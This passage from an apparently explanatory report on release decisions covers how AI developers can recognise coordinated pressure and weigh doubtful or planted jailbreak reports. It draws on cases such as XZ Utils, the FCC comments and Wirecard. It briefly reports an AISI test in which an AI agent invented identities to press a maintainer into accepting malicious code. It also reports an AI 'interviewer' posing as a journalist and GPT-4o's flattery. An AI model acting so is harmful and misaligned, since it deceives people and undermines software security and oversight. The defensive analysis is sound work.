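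Developers may have controls they keep private. Delaney and colleagues recommend telling regulators how many people have each level of access to internal models and how the company monitors them. This information would go in a confidential annex, because publishing it could help a malicious insider. They acknowledge that their advice on insider threats goes beyond current industry practice. A director preparing to approve a release can ask how many people could have changed the score on their own, without waiting for such an annex.

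## Handling coordinated pressure from outside

Someone who cannot alter a test result may still be able to wear down the people who act on it, and there are usually only a few of them. At Anthropic, two people decide whether a release can go ahead, and at any developer only a handful of staff may understand a particular test. When several people seem to want the same thing from a tired employee, giving in can seem sensible, and the employee may not have time to check who they are.

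### How XZ Utils changed hands

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files that is included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years without pay when, in October 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless improvement, and then sent more. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next from public emails and code records.

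On April 22, 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that Collin had not accepted one of Jia Tan's patches. Collin had already accepted four others. On May 19 another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and said Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. Over the next five weeks Kumar wrote four more times and Ens wrote once.

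On June 7 Kumar wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer, and that Collin had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". On June 14 Kumar told Collin that he was choking the project and asked why he was waiting to hand it over. A week later Ens wrote more kindly, expressing sympathy about Collin's health and suggesting that he hand over one of the two versions. On June 29 Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

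By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor among the project's test files. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux computers without logging in. A month later, more unknown accounts appeared and urged Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the latest release. Debian did so within two days. The next day Andres Freund, an engineer who had noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, reported the backdoor. It had mainly reached test versions of Linux.

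Nobody has proved that Kumar and Ens were fake. But the journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else online, even in stolen databases, and the two never appeared on the mailing list again. The timeline concludes that someone probably created them to push Collin, and says that the push worked. It is harder to say how much they mattered, because Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan when the list had seen only one complaint, and Jia Tan was doing useful work. The emails may have hurried Collin into something he was already considering.

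The timeline lists only seven emails from the two accounts over two months, so a developer that watched for sudden floods of messages would have missed them.

A similar attempt failed soon afterwards. Ginn and Arasaratnam's *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* describes a series of near-identical requests, emailed under different names to the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after widely used JavaScript software. The senders wanted the foundation to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" and to make them maintainers of a project they had barely worked on. The foundation gave none of them access. It expects people to earn that access over time, so its staff could refuse without first working out whether the senders were genuine.

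AI can now apply this kind of pressure too. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* cautions that the institute had switched off some safeguards and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

An AI developer is much better protected than Collin was, because it has paid staff, a security team and more than one person who can say no. But some of its employees may be in a similar position. For example, the only evaluator who understands the biology test may be three weeks behind. A stranger could not talk that evaluator into handing over control of a release, but a friendly contractor who offered to take over the late review might get to write its conclusions, particularly if two supposed colleagues from other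 companies had just complained about the delay.

### What larger campaigns have achieved

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported the state's finding that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that generated over 8.5 million comments, at about 50 cents each. The campaign's contractors copied names and addresses from their own files, and one used data from a breach. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments supporting the rules.

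The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million.

The FCC repealed the rules that December, but the fake comments probably did not persuade its chairman, Ajit Pai, who had voted against the rules in 2015. According to internal documents, the campaign was meant to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. A manager who already wants to release a model could likewise use a flood of supportive messages as cover. The fakes also buried more than four million other comments, some of which may have contained arguments the FCC needed to hear.

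The pro-China campaign against the rare-earths company Lynas exploited a real controversy. In 2019, Malaysian residents had raised concerns about the company's refinery. *The CCP's information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas* (Zhang, 2022) documents fake accounts that combined photographs of the real protests with unrelated pictures of illnesses. The operators replied within a few days to every tweet that used the hashtag #Lynas, but they were careless. They sometimes attacked an environmental writer named Mark Lynas by mistake, and they invited people to protests that had been scheduled for three years earlier.

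The security firm Mandiant attributed the posts to a network of thousands of fake accounts, in findings that HSToday reprinted. Insurance Journal's *China Digital Campaign Used Social Media to Target Mining Firms* (2022) reports that the network called for protests against the company's planned plant in Texas and, when none took place, passed off unrelated photographs as pictures of them. Few people responded to the posts, but Zhang found that Twitter ranked some of them near the top of searches such as "Lynas pollution", and one investment account expressed shock at the allegations. An employee who spends ten minutes looking up a company could therefore see the fake posts first.

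Some targets recognised the campaign more easily than others. Lynas's chief executive told The Japan Times (2022) that the company saw such posts every day, with identical wording. Appia, a Canadian mining company that the network also attacked, heard about the campaign from Mandiant, investigated, and could not work out what had happened.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns, one against data centres and one against OpenAI itself. The campaign against OpenAI falsely claimed that ChatGPT had suffered a data breach. OpenAI placed it in the lowest category of a standard scale of reach, meaning that the posts stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond the operators' own accounts. The company also found no meaningful spread of the data-centre posts.

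The operators behind the data-centre posts seem to have been more patient than those who attacked Lynas. OpenAI believes they worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The operators asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which discussed building believable everyday personas, keeping spare accounts and testing which topics attracted readers. Their low reach in June 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what they might achieve after another year of practice.

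OpenAI has a stake in this because it needs data centres and would benefit if people came to see opposition to them as a foreign plot. But it acknowledged that the accounts were exploiting concerns Americans already had. A concern about electricity bills can still be valid when fake accounts repeat it.

Investigators may also catch clumsy campaigns more often than skilled ones, so the known cases may be less effective than the undetected ones. In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier pointed out that the FCC fraud came to light because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI could produce convincing comments in large numbers. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a campaign today can word each comment differently.

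### The reporter from Acutus

The Wire by Acutus, the news site whose "Michael Chen" asked Nathan Calvin of Encode for an interview, had approached other AI safety advocates. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a February 2026 email in which Chen asked the campaign group to respond to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". The site also wrote about John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had made a remark about burning data centres. It said it had asked every client listed by Sherman's video firm whether they would keep working with the firm. Such questions put pressure on a critic's income, even if every client ignores them.

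Some of what people believe about Acutus rests on much better evidence than the rest. The table grades the main claims in Johnston's investigation.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of the articles | A detector classed 69% as fully and 28% as partly AI-generated, and the site's code includes a button for generating a draft | Strong |
| "Michael Chen" is an AI agent | The code mentions an "AI interviewer", and searches found no such reporter | Strong |
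| Novus Public Affairs, a public relations firm, runs the site | Its president shared two of the four known posts linking to the site, and many articles suit its clients | Suggestive |
| The super PAC Leading the Future paid for the site | Novus lists as a client a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC | Weak, with no record of a payment |
| OpenAI was behind it | OpenAI's president is a major donor to the super PAC | Weakest |

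Leading the Future said it had not known about the platform and did not use it. In a statement that Obsolete quotes, the super PAC said a vendor appeared to have used the site without its knowledge, and that it had dropped the vendor. It therefore acknowledged a connection, but not that it had ordered or known about the work. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC and does not direct Leading the Future, and that the support from OpenAI's president is personal.

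Johnston works for a watchdog group that often criticises OpenAI, which is a reason to look closely at the inferences about money. That affiliation matters less for the claims about AI, because anyone could inspect the site's code. By August the site had published nothing new, according to Plagiarism Today.

An employee who received Chen's email would have had enough reason to decline an interview without knowing who paid for the email. The site named no editors or reporters, and a search for Chen's name would have found nothing. At least one expert, a Harvard Business School professor, answered the site's questions and said afterwards that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with "independent journalists".

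Conversations like these may be more dangerous than a flood of posts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested slower, covert persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy for eight weeks moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

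Neither experiment tested specialists judging evidence in their own field, who may be harder to persuade. Still, if an outsider changes an employee's mind in conversation, an easy precaution is for the employee to write down the argument and give it to a colleague who was not there. A good argument should still convince the colleague, who probably won't be influenced by the outsider's charm.

### Wirecard and its critics

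A developer that learns to look for campaigns may start to see them where none exist. German authorities made this mistake in 2019 with Wirecard, a payments company then among the most valuable in the country.

In January 2019 the Financial Times began reporting allegations of forged contracts and false accounts at Wirecard's Singapore office, and the company's share price fell sharply. Wirecard said that speculators were working with journalists to drive the price down. This claim was believable because short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had bet heavily against the company. Wirecard's lawyers told prosecutors in Munich that another attack was coming, and the prosecutors passed the warning to BaFin, the financial regulator.

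On February 18 BaFin banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several traders. The newspaper asked an outside law firm to investigate, and the firm found no evidence of collusion.

In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in banks in the Philippines, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency within days. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists in September, and BaFin's president lost his job the following January.

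In February 2019 BaFin asked the private body that then checked German companies' accounts to examine Wirecard's. That body reportedly gave the job to one person, who had not finished when the company collapsed. The ban on short selling, by contrast, had taken only days. Investors could easily have concluded from the ban that BaFin had looked into the allegations and sided with Wirecard.

The authorities focused on who was criticising Wirecard and how those critics might profit. But the money would have been missing even if the short sellers had coordinated every trade. The short sellers had a financial reason to look for fraud, and some of them had found it.

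An AI developer is in a worse position than BaFin in one respect, because it would be judging accusations against itself. The executive who approved a release has an obvious reason to prefer to believe that its critics are fake. Someone who had no part in the criticised decision should therefore decide whether the developer is facing a campaign. The developer should also investigate the critics' claims, even if it concludes that the critics are fake.

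### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Complaints spread across Reddit and X, many under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users could have GPT-4o back.

The posts protesting the loss of GPT-4o came largely from real users, some of whom told journalists why they missed the model, and there is no sign that a hidden organiser produced the protest. An analyst looking for a deception campaign could still have made a case for one, because the posts began suddenly, shared a slogan and made the same demand, and some read as though GPT-4o had helped to write them. The researcher Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 of the posts and found that some people relied on GPT-4o for their work and others felt attached to it as a companion. The study could not confirm who was behind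 each account, so a few may have been fake.

The users were sincere, but that did not mean the model was safe. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. Some of the warmth that users wanted back may have been close to this flattery. Their posts were good evidence that removing the model overnight had upset people, which is itself a harm that a developer should consider. Learning how the model affected someone in a mental health crisis would require a study of such conversations, because the posts were poor evidence of this.

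The protest was also a poor measure of how many people cared. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could mean several hundred thousand people.

### Handling a surge of messages

Suppose the developer in the running example receives 3,000 messages demanding a delay four days before the planned release. Many of the senders say they are scientists. An investor phones the chief executive and asks for the release to go ahead on time, without identity checks. Two evaluators find threats in their personal email.

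#### Judge the arguments apart from their volume

An employee who has no say in the release should read the messages and list the separate claims in them. In this case there are four: a patched jailbreak still works, the model has explained how to grow a particular pathogen, the identity checks will shut out honest researchers, and the company cares only about money. Staff can test the first two in a day. The third is an argument about the safeguards and deserves an answer. The fourth may be sincere, but staff can't check it.

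The people deciding on the release should see this list and the test results before they hear how many messages arrived, so that they treat the jailbreak claim the same way whether one person or 2,000 people sent it. The list should also include the investor's request and any reasons the investor gave.

Volume carries information when people report what they have seen for themselves. If 300 users each describe a different dangerous answer, the developer probably has a serious problem, but 300 users repeating one screenshot amount to one report. Statisticians have a formula for cases in between. When *n* reports tend to share the same errors, they are worth about as much as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* measures how closely the errors match, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With a *ρ* of only 0.1, 3,000 messages are worth about ten independent reports, and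 another 3,000 would barely change that. Staff will not know the true value of *ρ*, but they can see from the formula why a huge number of messages may contain very little evidence.

#### Test for coordination

Someone outside the release team can look for signs that a few people sent many of the messages. Each sign in the table has appeared in a real or probable campaign, but each can have an innocent cause.

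| Sign | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The senders have no history elsewhere | XZ Utils | Privacy-minded people use a new address |
| Many accounts opened at about the same time | Lynas and the false ChatGPT breach claims | A news event led people to join |
| The wording is the same | Lynas and OpenJS | Supporters copied a petition or used the same chatbot |
| Accounts share the same unrelated post within hours | The false ChatGPT breach claims | The post was popular that day |
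| The named senders did not write the messages | The FCC comments | Someone else in the household wrote them |

Several signs together are stronger evidence than any one alone. In the Lynas case, CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining* lists clustered creation dates, English-sounding names followed by random characters, and identical posts about sport. The #keep4o protest would have matched two or three rows of the table, so staff should look for evidence that distinguishes fake senders from real people who have organised.

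The most direct way for staff to check whether messages came from the people named on them is to choose 30 senders at random, find their contact details independently, and ask whether they wrote the message. If one name in ten were false, a sample of 30 would include at least one false name about 96% of the time. Some real people won't answer, so silence is only weak evidence of a false name. If someone clearly denies sending the message, staff should treat that as strong evidence and widen the sample.

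None of this would help much against seven emails. When there are only a few messages, it is more useful to look at what the senders want. People often complain that software is out of date, but it's odd for strangers to care who has permission to change it. Staff should ask a colleague to look at any request that would give someone additional control over a test, a safeguard or a decision, however polite it is.

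If the developer finds fake senders, it should stop treating the number of messages as a sign of public feeling, but this doesn't change the result of the jailbreak test.

#### Keep public relations out of the safety judgment

During a pressure campaign, communications staff answer journalists and can warn executives that customers may leave. But the safety team should write, date and sign its judgment before it reads any estimate of the public reaction.

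This separation cannot be complete, because the chief executive has to consider both documents and will have seen the headlines. But keeping them separate at least lets reviewers see which one changed the outcome. If the safety team recommends identity checks and the chief executive drops them after the investor's call, reviewers can see that no new safety evidence had arrived.

Communications staff should also avoid promising a result while tests are under way. A company that has announced that its model is "completely safe" will find it harder to accept a test showing otherwise. If a company has publicly blamed criticism on foreign bots, it will find it harder to admit that some of the criticism was correct.

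#### Shield individuals from threats

The two evaluators should be able to pass the threats to security staff immediately and stop reading them. Security staff can then contact the police, check whether the evaluators' home addresses are online, and arrange protection if needed. The danger is real, since someone attacked Altman's home in 2026. PauseAI says Acutus quickly used that attack against the group. A threat is a reason to investigate its sender, but it is not evidence about other people who hold the same opinion.

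An evaluator who feels unable to continue should be free to step back without damaging their career. But an attacker could exploit this by frightening an inconvenient evaluator into leaving. The developer therefore needs a deputy evaluator who already knows the evidence, and should keep the first evaluator's written findings on file. If the deputy reaches a different conclusion, a third person should find out why.

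Less dramatic pressure also wears people down. Messages about a release can go to a shared address instead of named employees, and staff can take turns reading them. Ginn and Arasaratnam advise maintainers to notice when a conversation leaves them feeling inadequate, or when urgency tempts them to skip a check. They regard support for maintainers as the main deterrent. Collin had told strangers on a public list that he was struggling, and within two weeks Ens was citing this as a reason for him to give up part of his project. An evaluator who is struggling should have a manager who will reduce their workload.

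#### Record every contact

Everyone involved in the decision should log any outside attempt to influence it, including calls from investors, officials, board members and friends. Each entry should record the time, who made the request, what they asked for, their reasons, and whether they had seen the evidence themselves or heard about it from someone else. That last detail would have helped officials in the hours before the Fable 5 withdrawal, when several companies were calling about what may have been the same finding.

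Each log entry can be just a few lines, since busy staff will stop making entries if they take too long. One person should read the whole log every day during the week before a release. If five evaluators each had a pleasant call from a different consultant, only the person reading the log would notice that all five consultants had recommended the same contractor.

The log should cover attempts to influence a particular decision. It should leave out private conversations and anything sent through the whistleblower channel, so that it does not become a way of watching employees. An employee who tells a friend outside the company that they are worried about the release has not been targeted by a campaign and has nothing to record.

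## Deciding while the evidence is in doubt

A developer often has to act before its staff have finished testing a jailbreak, tracing a document or calling an official back. At that point they may know that a report is doubtful, but not whether it is false. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, drew on psychology experiments to explain why people handle such doubt badly. They tend to either accept or reject a source outright, then treat what it told them as certain or ignore it. Someone who accepts information that is 80% likely to be accurate will reason as if it were 100%. Even a rough probability is better, because it lets staff take a doubtful report seriously without believing it.

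### What a report is worth when someone may have planted it

Suppose the developer in the running example has released its model, and a stranger reports a jailbreak that gets it to give serious help with a biological weapon. Repeating the test will take a week, because a biologist has to judge the answers. The numbers in this example are invented.

Before the report arrived, staff thought there was a 5% chance that such a jailbreak existed. If one exists, a report like this appears 60% of the time. If none exists, a report still appears 2% of the time, because people make honest mistakes. Out of 1,000 situations like this, 50 would involve a real jailbreak, and 30 of those would produce a report. The other 950 would produce 19 false reports. That makes 30 true reports out of 49, so the chance that this one is true is about 61%.

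Now suppose attackers have started planting reports, and false ones appear 10% of the time. The same 1,000 situations would produce 95 false reports alongside the 30 true ones, so the chance that a report is true would fall to about 24%, even if its wording were the same as before.

Staff then repeat the test. A replication succeeds in 90% of cases where the jailbreak is real. It also succeeds in 5% of cases where the report is false, perhaps because the model gives an answer that only looks dangerous.

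| What staff know | Real jailbreaks | False reports | Chance the jailbreak is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report has arrived, and nobody is planting them | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| A report has arrived, and attackers plant some | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Attackers plant some, and the replication succeeds | 27 | About 5 | 85% |
| Attackers plant some, and the replication fails | 3 | About 90 | 3% |

The replication is so informative because the attacker cannot influence it. If an insider could make it succeed for half of the false reports, a success would raise the chance that the report is true only to 36%. If an insider could make it fail for half of the real jailbreaks, a failure would leave that chance at 14%, not 3%. The person who repeats the test should therefore have had no contact with the sender and no part in building the safeguard.

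### Three reports from one origin

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. With planting, a report is six times as likely when the jailbreak is real (60%) as when it is not (10%), so one report moves the odds to 6 to 19, or 24%, as before. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6, giving 216 to 19, or 92%.

But suppose one person sent all three reports under different names, or sent one report that two honest people then passed on. Once the first report existed, the other two would have arrived whether or not the jailbreak was real, so they don't change the odds, and the chance stays at 24%. Staff who counted the reports separately would think a probably false report was almost certainly true.

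In an intermediate case, a second researcher runs the stranger's prompts on their own account. This adds some evidence, but less than an independent discovery would, because both researchers may have misread the same useless answer.

People can make this mistake even when they do the arithmetic. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) tested two formal methods for judging evidence, one based on the same rule of probability as the example above. Neither method improved accuracy or handled overlapping evidence well. It seems sensible for staff to sort reports by origin before any calculation, then enter one figure for each origin.

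### What each response costs

Whether 24% is high enough to act on depends on how much harm the action itself would cause. Suppose that ignoring a real jailbreak would cause 10 units of harm. A holding measure, in this case blocking detailed laboratory questions for a week from anyone whose identity the developer has not checked, would cause 1 unit. Withdrawing the model completely would cause 6. Assume for now that either measure would prevent all 10 units of harm from the jailbreak.

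If the probability that the jailbreak is real is *p*, doing nothing has an expected loss of 10*p*. The hold is worth taking when *p* is above 10% (10*p* > 1), and withdrawal is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 60% (10*p* > 6).

If the report has a 24% chance of being true, the expected loss is 2.4 from doing nothing, 1 from the hold and 6 from withdrawal, so the developer should impose the hold. If staff had overlooked the possibility that the evidence was planted, they would have put the chance at 61%, and withdrawal would have looked slightly better than doing nothing. A developer that had prepared no intermediate measure might then have withdrawn its model because of a report that had about a three-in-four chance of being false.

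Nobody knows how often attackers plant reports, but the hold is worthwhile until false reports appear about 28% of the time. Colleagues who disagree about whether the figure is 5% or 20% can therefore still agree to impose it. Withdrawal is justified only if the figure is no higher than 2.1%. A small error in the estimate could reverse that decision, which is a reason to repeat the test before doing anything drastic.

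A hold that prevents the whole loss is always better than withdrawal, since it gives the same protection for less. Withdrawal makes sense only if the hold prevents just part of the loss. Suppose attackers can buy verified accounts, so the hold prevents only 40% of the loss. The total expected loss with the hold is then 1 + 6*p*. The hold is better than doing nothing only if *p* is above 25%, and withdrawal is better than the hold if *p* is above 83%. At 24%, the hold would no longer quite be worth it. At 85%, after a successful replication, the developer should withdraw the model. The developer therefore needs to know in advance how well its restrictions work, which it can find out by trying to get round them.

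Real harms are hard to measure in a common unit, and people will disagree about how to weigh lost customers against a small chance of many deaths. Writing the numbers down doesn't settle that disagreement, but it lets two colleagues see whether they differ about the evidence or about the stakes.

### When the attacker knows the rule

An attacker who learns that the developer imposes a hold whenever staff think a report is more than 10% likely to be true only has to make a forged report seem that likely. If a forgery takes an afternoon and each hold does the developer 1 unit of damage, eleven afternoons of forgery do more damage than one real jailbreak that staff ignored. Each hold would have been the right decision given what staff knew, so a reviewer who looked at them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

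Repeated false alarms can also make later false reassurance easier to believe. Heuer described how an enemy could provoke a military watch office into announcing several attacks that never came, so that people would doubt the next warning. Strictly following a probability threshold doesn't prevent this. If planted reports raised the false-report rate to 30%, the chance that any one report was true would fall to about 9.5%. That is below the threshold, so a developer that followed its rule would ignore every report, including the real one.

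Shorter holds help with both problems. If staff have prepared well enough to repeat the test in a day, each hold causes about a seventh of the loss, and eleven holds cause a combined loss of 1.6. The threshold also drops to about 1.4%, so the developer could still justify checking reports during a flood.

If a hold ends automatically at its time limit, an attacker can keep staff busy until then, but if it renews automatically, a measure meant to last a day may last a year. It is better to have someone who did not impose the hold decide at the time limit whether to extend it, and write down what staff have learned since it began.

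Narrower restrictions also make each forgery less rewarding. Blocking one kind of request from new accounts might affect a tenth of the users that a general restriction would, and do roughly a tenth as much damage. But a narrow restriction is easier to get around, and the earlier calculation shows how quickly a hold stops being worthwhile as evasion gets easier. Attackers can also learn which forgeries worked by watching which restrictions appear.

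If staff always check a reported prompt by running it 20 times with the same settings and judging the answers with the same software, someone can design a report to pass that test. Staff should try to replicate every report, so that an honest reporter doesn't lose out by chance. But they can choose at random who does the replication, which harder tasks to add, and whether to ask the sender for account records or a conversation. The developer can keep these details private as long as its board or an outside assessor can see them. Without that oversight, the developer could use secrecy to hide careless decisions.

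Staff should also keep separate figures for different kinds of report. If most planted reports come from week-old accounts and include only a screenshot, the 30% figure applies to reports like those. A researcher whose identity staff have confirmed, and who has been right four times, should not lose credibility because strangers sent forgeries.

### Comparing the possible explanations

The example so far has only two possibilities, that the jailbreak is real or that it isn't. Intelligence agencies teach a method for considering more, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Heuer developed it at the CIA in the 1970s, and the agency includes it in *A Tradecraft Primer*, its handbook of such techniques. In his 1999 book chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he recommended it especially for controversial questions, where analysts want a record of what they considered.

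Analysts list every reasonable explanation and every important piece of evidence, and mark whether each piece fits each explanation. They set aside evidence that fits every explanation, since it cannot help them choose. They prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most in its favour. Finally, they check whether the result depends on one or two pieces of evidence, and note what future evidence would change their minds.

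This is how it might look for the stranger's report, with invented findings.

| Evidence | The jailbreak is real | The sender made an honest mistake | Someone invented the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript contains detailed laboratory steps | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The sender refuses to give a name | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The prompt fails in 60 attempts | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| The account the sender named has no such conversation | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |

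The table shows that a refusal to give a name, though it feels suspicious, does not help at all in detecting deception, because a frightened employee would refuse too. The missing conversation is much more informative if the developer's logs are complete.

Another serious weakness of the table is that it tends to favor forgery. Heuer himself pointed out that once people assume deception, they can make almost any evidence fit it, and gave the CIA's treatment of Nosenko as an example. The right-hand column will therefore tend to fill up with "Fits", and the method prefers the explanation with the fewest conflicts. Counting conflicts also ignores how common each explanation is to begin with, and honest mistakes may be far more common than forgeries. Before they start checking, staff should write down what would count against forgery, such as finding the original conversation in the logs.

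#### What happened when researchers tested ACH

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most direct test. The researchers randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to two groups and gave one group half a day's training in ACH. All 50 then tried to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's size and had 12 pieces of information about the man, so the researchers could calculate the right answer.

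Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose the correct tribe, as did eight of the 24 in the other group who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

The ACH training did make analysts more likely to consider all the evidence, ask which items were informative, and test whether their conclusion would survive a change in assumptions. But only three of the trained analysts took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. Tribe sizes are the same kind of information as the 5% in the jailbreak example, and leaving them out can make an estimate badly wrong. Only five of the trained analysts followed the instruction to judge by conflicting evidence alone, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table.

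The experiment was small, and its analysts had only 14 months' experience on average. The puzzle was also much tidier than real work. The captive had taken a "truth serum", so nobody had to consider whether the information was false. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method which fails on an easy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That seems reasonable, but the experiment did not measure whether ACH helps analysts notice deception.

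*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) studied the probabilities that the same analysts gave. Those who used ACH were less consistent and slightly less accurate. Both papers describe the same experiment, so they are not independent evidence against the method.

A larger test came closer to the problem of doubtful reports. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came partly from informants, with grades for their reliability and the credibility of what they said. ACH gave no advantage. When two cases had equivalent evidence, people using ACH gave estimates that differed by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for everyone else, though the gap between the groups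 could be chance.

Two other results should worry anyone who handles anonymous tips. When people using ACH had rated evidence as no better than a coin toss, they still gave it about a third of the weight of perfect evidence, so a worthless report can still push a judgment in the direction it points. Both groups also moved too little overall. Based on their own ratings of the sources, their estimates should have ended up about 33 points from even odds, but they ended up only 13 points away. Karvetski and Mandel also mention that in the experiment on overlapping evidence, people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly matching pieces as independent, and that making the overlap more obvious made this worse.

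Results outside intelligence work have been no better. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), law students showed no bias for the method to correct, and apparently did not apply it properly. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tested whether it would stop mock expert witnesses from favouring the side that had hired them. Product on Purpose's research review, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, reports that it made no significant difference. The review also describes an experiment in which 222 law students became more confident after using ACH, but no more accurate. That could be dangerous in a release meeting, where a neat table might reassure people more than it should.

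A few results are more encouraging. A 2008 experiment found that ACH reduced bias in people with no experience of intelligence analysis, but it had only 24 participants. Product on Purpose reports that people relied less on evidence that merely agreed with a favoured explanation when researchers swapped the table's rows and columns, putting explanations in the rows and evidence in the columns. The usual layout did not have this effect.

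A developer could still use such a table to record what staff considered and find where they disagree, but it should not treat the column with the fewest conflicts as the answer. Counting cases out of 1,000, as in the jailbreak example, may be a little more helpful. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which intelligence analysts had a short lesson in drawing such counts as a tree. The share who always chose the explanation they had rated as more likely rose from 53% to 83%. However, this measured whether each analyst's answers were consistent with each other, not whether they were right.

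#### Checklists for deception

Intelligence analysts also have checklists for deciding when to suspect a source. IrregularChat Wiki's *Deception Detection* explains two of them. Using MOM (motive, opportunity and means), an analyst checks whether the source has a reason to deceive, controls what the analyst sees, and has the necessary resources and skill. Using POP (past opposition practices), the analyst checks whether this opponent has done something similar before. Shaping Tomorrow's version adds checks on whether somebody else controls the source and whether the evidence is accurate, complete and corroborated.

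Asking who had the means or motive to forge a transcript has become less useful, because almost anyone can now forge one and many people could gain from it. Asking who had the opportunity is more useful. If the only evidence is a screenshot the sender chose, the sender controls everything staff can see. Staff can take away that control by asking for the prompts and running them.

The experiments described above tested ACH, not these checklists, so the case for the checklists rests on experience. Shaping Tomorrow warns that people who use one may start to see deceptions that aren't there. MacDonald, in a guide to the same technique, suggests being suspicious of a report if believing it would mean changing a key assumption. This advice is sound up to a point, but a developer that followed it strictly would reject any true warning that contradicted a key assumption.

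History gives some reason to worry about this. Heuer cites a study by Barton Whaley of 68 cases of military surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. In ten of them, one side's detailed attack plans reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five sets of plans that were fake and dismissed as fakes four of the five that were real. Officers who knew the enemy might deceive them were therefore wrong in nine of the ten cases, though ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and wartime commanders had no way to rerun a test.

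### Evidence for loosening a safeguard

The doubtful reports discussed so far have been warnings of danger. A developer may also receive doubtful evidence that it can relax its safeguards, like the leaked slide in the running example, which claimed that a rival was about to release an equally capable model without identity checks.

Developers have good reason to demand more of reassuring evidence. In Whaley's study, deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited something the target already believed. Historians are more likely to study deceptions that worked, so the success rate is probably too high. The psychology is still plausible, because it is much easier to strengthen a belief than to change one, and a company that has spent a year preparing a release would like to believe that it can go ahead. Heuer adds that telling people to watch out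 for deception may not help, because they will probably dismiss whatever does not fit their expectations. A company that expects its model to be safe would probably dismiss a warning that it isn't. False reassurance is also harder to undo than a false alarm.

But caution also harms people. The Fable 5 withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it for defensive security work. Restrictions block students and doctors as well as attackers, and some of those people will move to a model with weaker protections. In a similar argument about surprise attacks, Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five of them and concluded that governments should give more weight to specific warning signs. Heuer replied that Ben-Zvi had not looked at the occasions when governments were right to discount alarming signs, and that always giving such signs more weight would cause more false alarms.

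Weighing the harm from each choice already builds in much of the extra caution. If keeping the identity checks does 1 unit of harm and dropping them when they are needed does 10, the developer should drop them only when it is more than 90% sure that they are unnecessary. A 10% suspicion was enough to impose a hold. Demanding 99% certainty because mistakes about safety are so serious would count that seriousness twice.

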